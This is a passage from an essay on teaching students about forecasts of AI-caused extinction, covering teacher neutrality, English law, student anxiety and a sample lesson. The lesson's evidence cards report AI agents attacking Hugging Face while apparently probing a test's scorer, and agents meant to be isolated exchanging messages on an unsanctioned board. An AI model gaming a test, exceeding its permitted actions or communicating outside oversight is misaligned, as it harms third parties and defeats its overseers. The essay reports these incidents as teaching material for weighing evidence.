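Compared with a structured controversy, the diagrams make it easier to see that one side has better support. They also let a student say that a fact is true but irrelevant, or that it fits both explanations equally well, which an advocate has little reason to admit. But Lombardi's students were explaining something that had already happened, and scientists knew the answer. Nobody knows the right probability of human extinction, so teachers can't score a diagram by whether it moves students towards it. The method suits AI better when students use it to explain a past incident and discuss the forecast without it.

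### Whether teachers should give their own view

McAvoy, in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, distinguishes sharing a view, which means presenting it as one among many, from advocating it, which means trying to convince the class. In a study by Hess and McAvoy, 79% of 518 high-school students thought it fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions. In interviews, students who liked this still felt strongly that teachers shouldn't preach.

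Teachers also reveal opinions without meaning to. McAvoy gives the example of an economics teacher who remarks that all the indicators improved under President Obama and that anyone who says otherwise doesn't know what they are talking about. The teacher probably thinks she is stating a fact, but whether the indicators improved depends on which ones she picks and which years she compares. In an AI lesson, a teacher might similarly say "Of course, this is all just hype" or "Everyone who works on it is terrified." Research that McAvoy cites found that teachers who make such remarks typically don't remember them and believe they keep their views out of class.

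Hand thinks the difference between directive and non-directive teaching lies in the teacher's intention. Tillson replies that behaviour matters too, because a teacher can steer a class by nodding at one answer and raising an eyebrow at another, whatever she intends. He also thinks "I believe" puts less pressure on students than a flat assertion or "we believe". Warnick and Smith favour what they call soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher openly endorses a position, gives her reasons and invites students to say why she might be wrong. This could work well with adults, but on a question as uncertain as extinction from AI, younger students may remember the teacher's guess as the answer.

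A teacher's opinion is particularly likely to influence students if she gives it as a number. If she says her p(doom) is 30%, students may choose estimates near it even if they reject her reasons. She would do better to wait until they have handed in their written work and then, if they ask, give her view and the best argument against it. Refusing to answer may seem evasive after she has spent an hour asking them to be open about what they think.

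### The law in England

Sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996 require schools in England to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching. When schools bring political issues to pupils' attention, they must take reasonably practicable steps to offer a balanced presentation of opposing views. In 2007 a High Court judge considered these duties after a school governor objected to the government's distribution of Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*. He decided that "balanced" means fair and dispassionate and does not require equal time.

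The Department for Education's 2022 guidance on political impartiality also distinguishes scientific facts from political issues. It says that schools teaching the science of climate change needn't present unsubstantiated claims that humans aren't causing it, but that possible solutions may be a political issue. By the same reasoning, a teacher can describe the attack on Hugging Face without presenting claims that it didn't happen, but should present opposing views if the class discusses whether governments ought to pause AI development. A cautious school would also treat the forecast of extinction as a political opinion because it is so closely tied to arguments about regulation, although it isn't one in itself.

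The guidance advises teachers to avoid expressing their own political views unless they are confident that this won't amount to promoting those views. It doesn't forbid them to have opinions or answer honestly. These duties apply to schools, not universities, where lecturers teach adults and can usually be more open about their position.

### Students who are frightened

Some students will take a forecast of extinction personally. A teacher can't honestly promise them that it is wrong, but she can give them facts that frightened people tend to miss. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, also said that the risk from present models is low. A forecast of just over 10% implies a nearly 90% chance that extinction won't happen. Many researchers who have thought about the question put the risk far lower than he does. Mentioning only the low forecasts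 would misinform students, even if it comforted them.

Climate teachers have faced a similar problem. In the survey by Plutzer and colleagues, 88% of teachers who covered global warming discussed things students could do themselves, such as walking to school, and two-thirds discussed related careers, although some observers worry that these lessons are all "doom and gloom". Discussing careers would also suit lessons on AI, since people can work on making AI safer or on regulating it. Advice about personal habits would suit them poorly, because a 14-year-old can't do much about superintelligence by using a chatbot less, and it would be unkind to suggest that the outcome depends on her.

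Brookings' *Teaching controversial issues* describes teachers who agree on discussion rules with their classes, such as listening actively and disagreeing respectfully, and who start the year with less contentious subjects before moving on to emotional ones. A lesson on extinction should therefore come after the class has practised discussing easier subjects. Teachers can also warn students of the subject in advance, avoid making them share their own forecasts, and let a distressed student examine headlines instead of arguing that humanity will die. If a student is still frightened after the lesson, a member of the pastoral staff should talk to them.

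### What current courses say about evidence

The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025. Its 22 competences are mainly about using, managing and understanding AI. One is evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output, and others cover social bias and AI's energy use. These skills would also help students question forecasts, but none of the competences is about judging predictions of catastrophe. A school could therefore follow the draft closely without explaining why experts disagree about AI's long-term dangers.

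Courses in AI safety have the opposite emphasis. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the basis of a free online course from the Center for AI Safety, groups catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. It draws on safety engineering and past disasters such as Chernobyl. Chernobyl is good evidence that an organisation handling something dangerous can fail badly, but much less direct evidence about an AI that resists control, because a reactor has no goals. A lecturer using the book could ask students which of the four groups of risks the historical cases provide the strongest evidence for.

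Another textbook project, the AI Safety Atlas, includes Grey and Segerie (2025), *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a long survey of AI dangers. It distinguishes recoverable catastrophes that affect about a tenth of humanity from existential ones. Its opening chart shows risks rising with capabilities. According to the caption, the curves are illustrative and not a forecast, but students may remember them without that caveat.

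Grey and Segerie say they demonstrate "how existing trends could escalate to catastrophic outcomes". An argument can show that an outcome is possible without showing how likely it is, and students need help distinguishing the two. The survey cites a database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including self-driving car crashes and biased hiring decisions, which is real evidence of present harms. It also reproduces grades from a 2025 index in which no AI company scored above D for planning against existential risks. The grades measure how well companies have prepared for such a danger, not how likely it is.

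An appendix to the survey lists named people's p(doom) figures. The list shows students how widely opinions vary, but they may end up comparing figures that refer to different outcomes and dates. It also over-represents people famous enough to be asked, and most researchers never announce a p(doom). A lecturer could have each student trace one figure to the original statement and add the outcome, the deadline and any condition, writing "not stated" for any detail the speaker didn't give. The class will probably find that many of the figures can't be compared.

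### A 90-minute lesson on one forecast

The following lesson is for students aged about 15 and over and uses Hubinger's forecast of September 2026. Each group of four needs a copy of his posts, two press versions of the forecast, four evidence cards, a blank diagram and a sheet of arguments from both sides. The press versions are the Los Angeles Times summary, which attributed the estimate to several researchers and said "this decade", and TRT Haber's headline, which named nobody and gave no date.

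| Minutes | What students do |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Go over the rules for discussion and read Hubinger's posts |
| 10–25 | Find the speaker, outcome, date and conditions in the posts, then list what each press version changed |
| 25–45 | Draw the evidence diagram and explain two of its arrows |
| 45–70 | Hold a short structured controversy on whether the forecast is too high |
| 70–85 | Answer the written questions alone |
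| 85–90 | Ask the teacher anything, including what she thinks |

The diagram is about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One explanation is that they did it to do well in the test, and the other is that they were trying to free themselves from human control. The table lists arrows that a careful student might draw.

| Evidence card | Doing well in the test | Escaping human control |
|---|---|---|
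| METR studied the agents' behaviour and thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked | Strongly supports | Contradicts |
| The attack took place during a test of hacking skills | Supports | Nothing to do with it |
| Supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board | Supports | Supports |
| The length of software task that AI can complete has grown from minutes to hours since 2023 | Nothing to do with it | Nothing to do with it |

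Students may draw some arrows differently, and the teacher should accept this if their reasons are good. The card about longer tasks often matters in discussions of AI risk, but here it shows only what AI can do, not why these agents did it. Before moving on, the teacher asks, "If the agents were only trying to pass a test, should that make us less worried?" Some students will say yes, because the agents weren't seeking power. Others may answer that an AI doesn't need to want power to do harm.

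For the controversy, one pair argues that Hubinger's forecast is too high and the other that it isn't. The first pair's sheet includes Eric Xing's point that making and spreading a deadly virus is much harder than designing one, and the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The second pair's sheet includes the agents' attack and the finding that forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Pairs have five minutes to prepare, three minutes each to present and five for open discussion. Each pair then argues the other side for two minutes, and both spend the last five writing down what they agree on and which new fact would most change their minds.

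Johnson and colleagues have students do their own research and write a full report, so 25 minutes is unlikely to produce the benefits found in their meta-analysis. A teacher with two lessons could spend one entirely on the controversy.

The written questions start with an invented news report: "Scientists have found a 10% chance that today's chatbots will kill everyone by 2030." Students correct it using Hubinger's posts and then answer three more questions.

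| Question | Marks | A full answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the news report? | 4 | It was one man's opinion and not a finding. He said more than 10%. He meant future superintelligence and called the risk from present models low. His period was the next decade, which ends in 2036. |
| What are the best reasons for thinking the forecast too high, and for thinking it isn't? | 4 | One relevant reason for each view, with an explanation of how it bears on the forecast |
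| What does the attack on Hugging Face tell us about extinction? | 2 | It shows that AI agents can do harm nobody asked for, but not that they could or would kill everyone |
| A friend says, "The evidence is weak, so the chance must be tiny." Is she right? | 2 | No. Weak evidence is a reason to be unsure, and doesn't show that the chance is low or high. |

A student who thinks Hubinger is a crank and one who thinks he is too optimistic can both get 12 out of 12. A student who agrees with the teacher but says scientists have measured the risk will lose marks. To check that she isn't rewarding students who share her opinion, the teacher can have a colleague with a different view mark a few answers about reasons without seeing the marks she gave.
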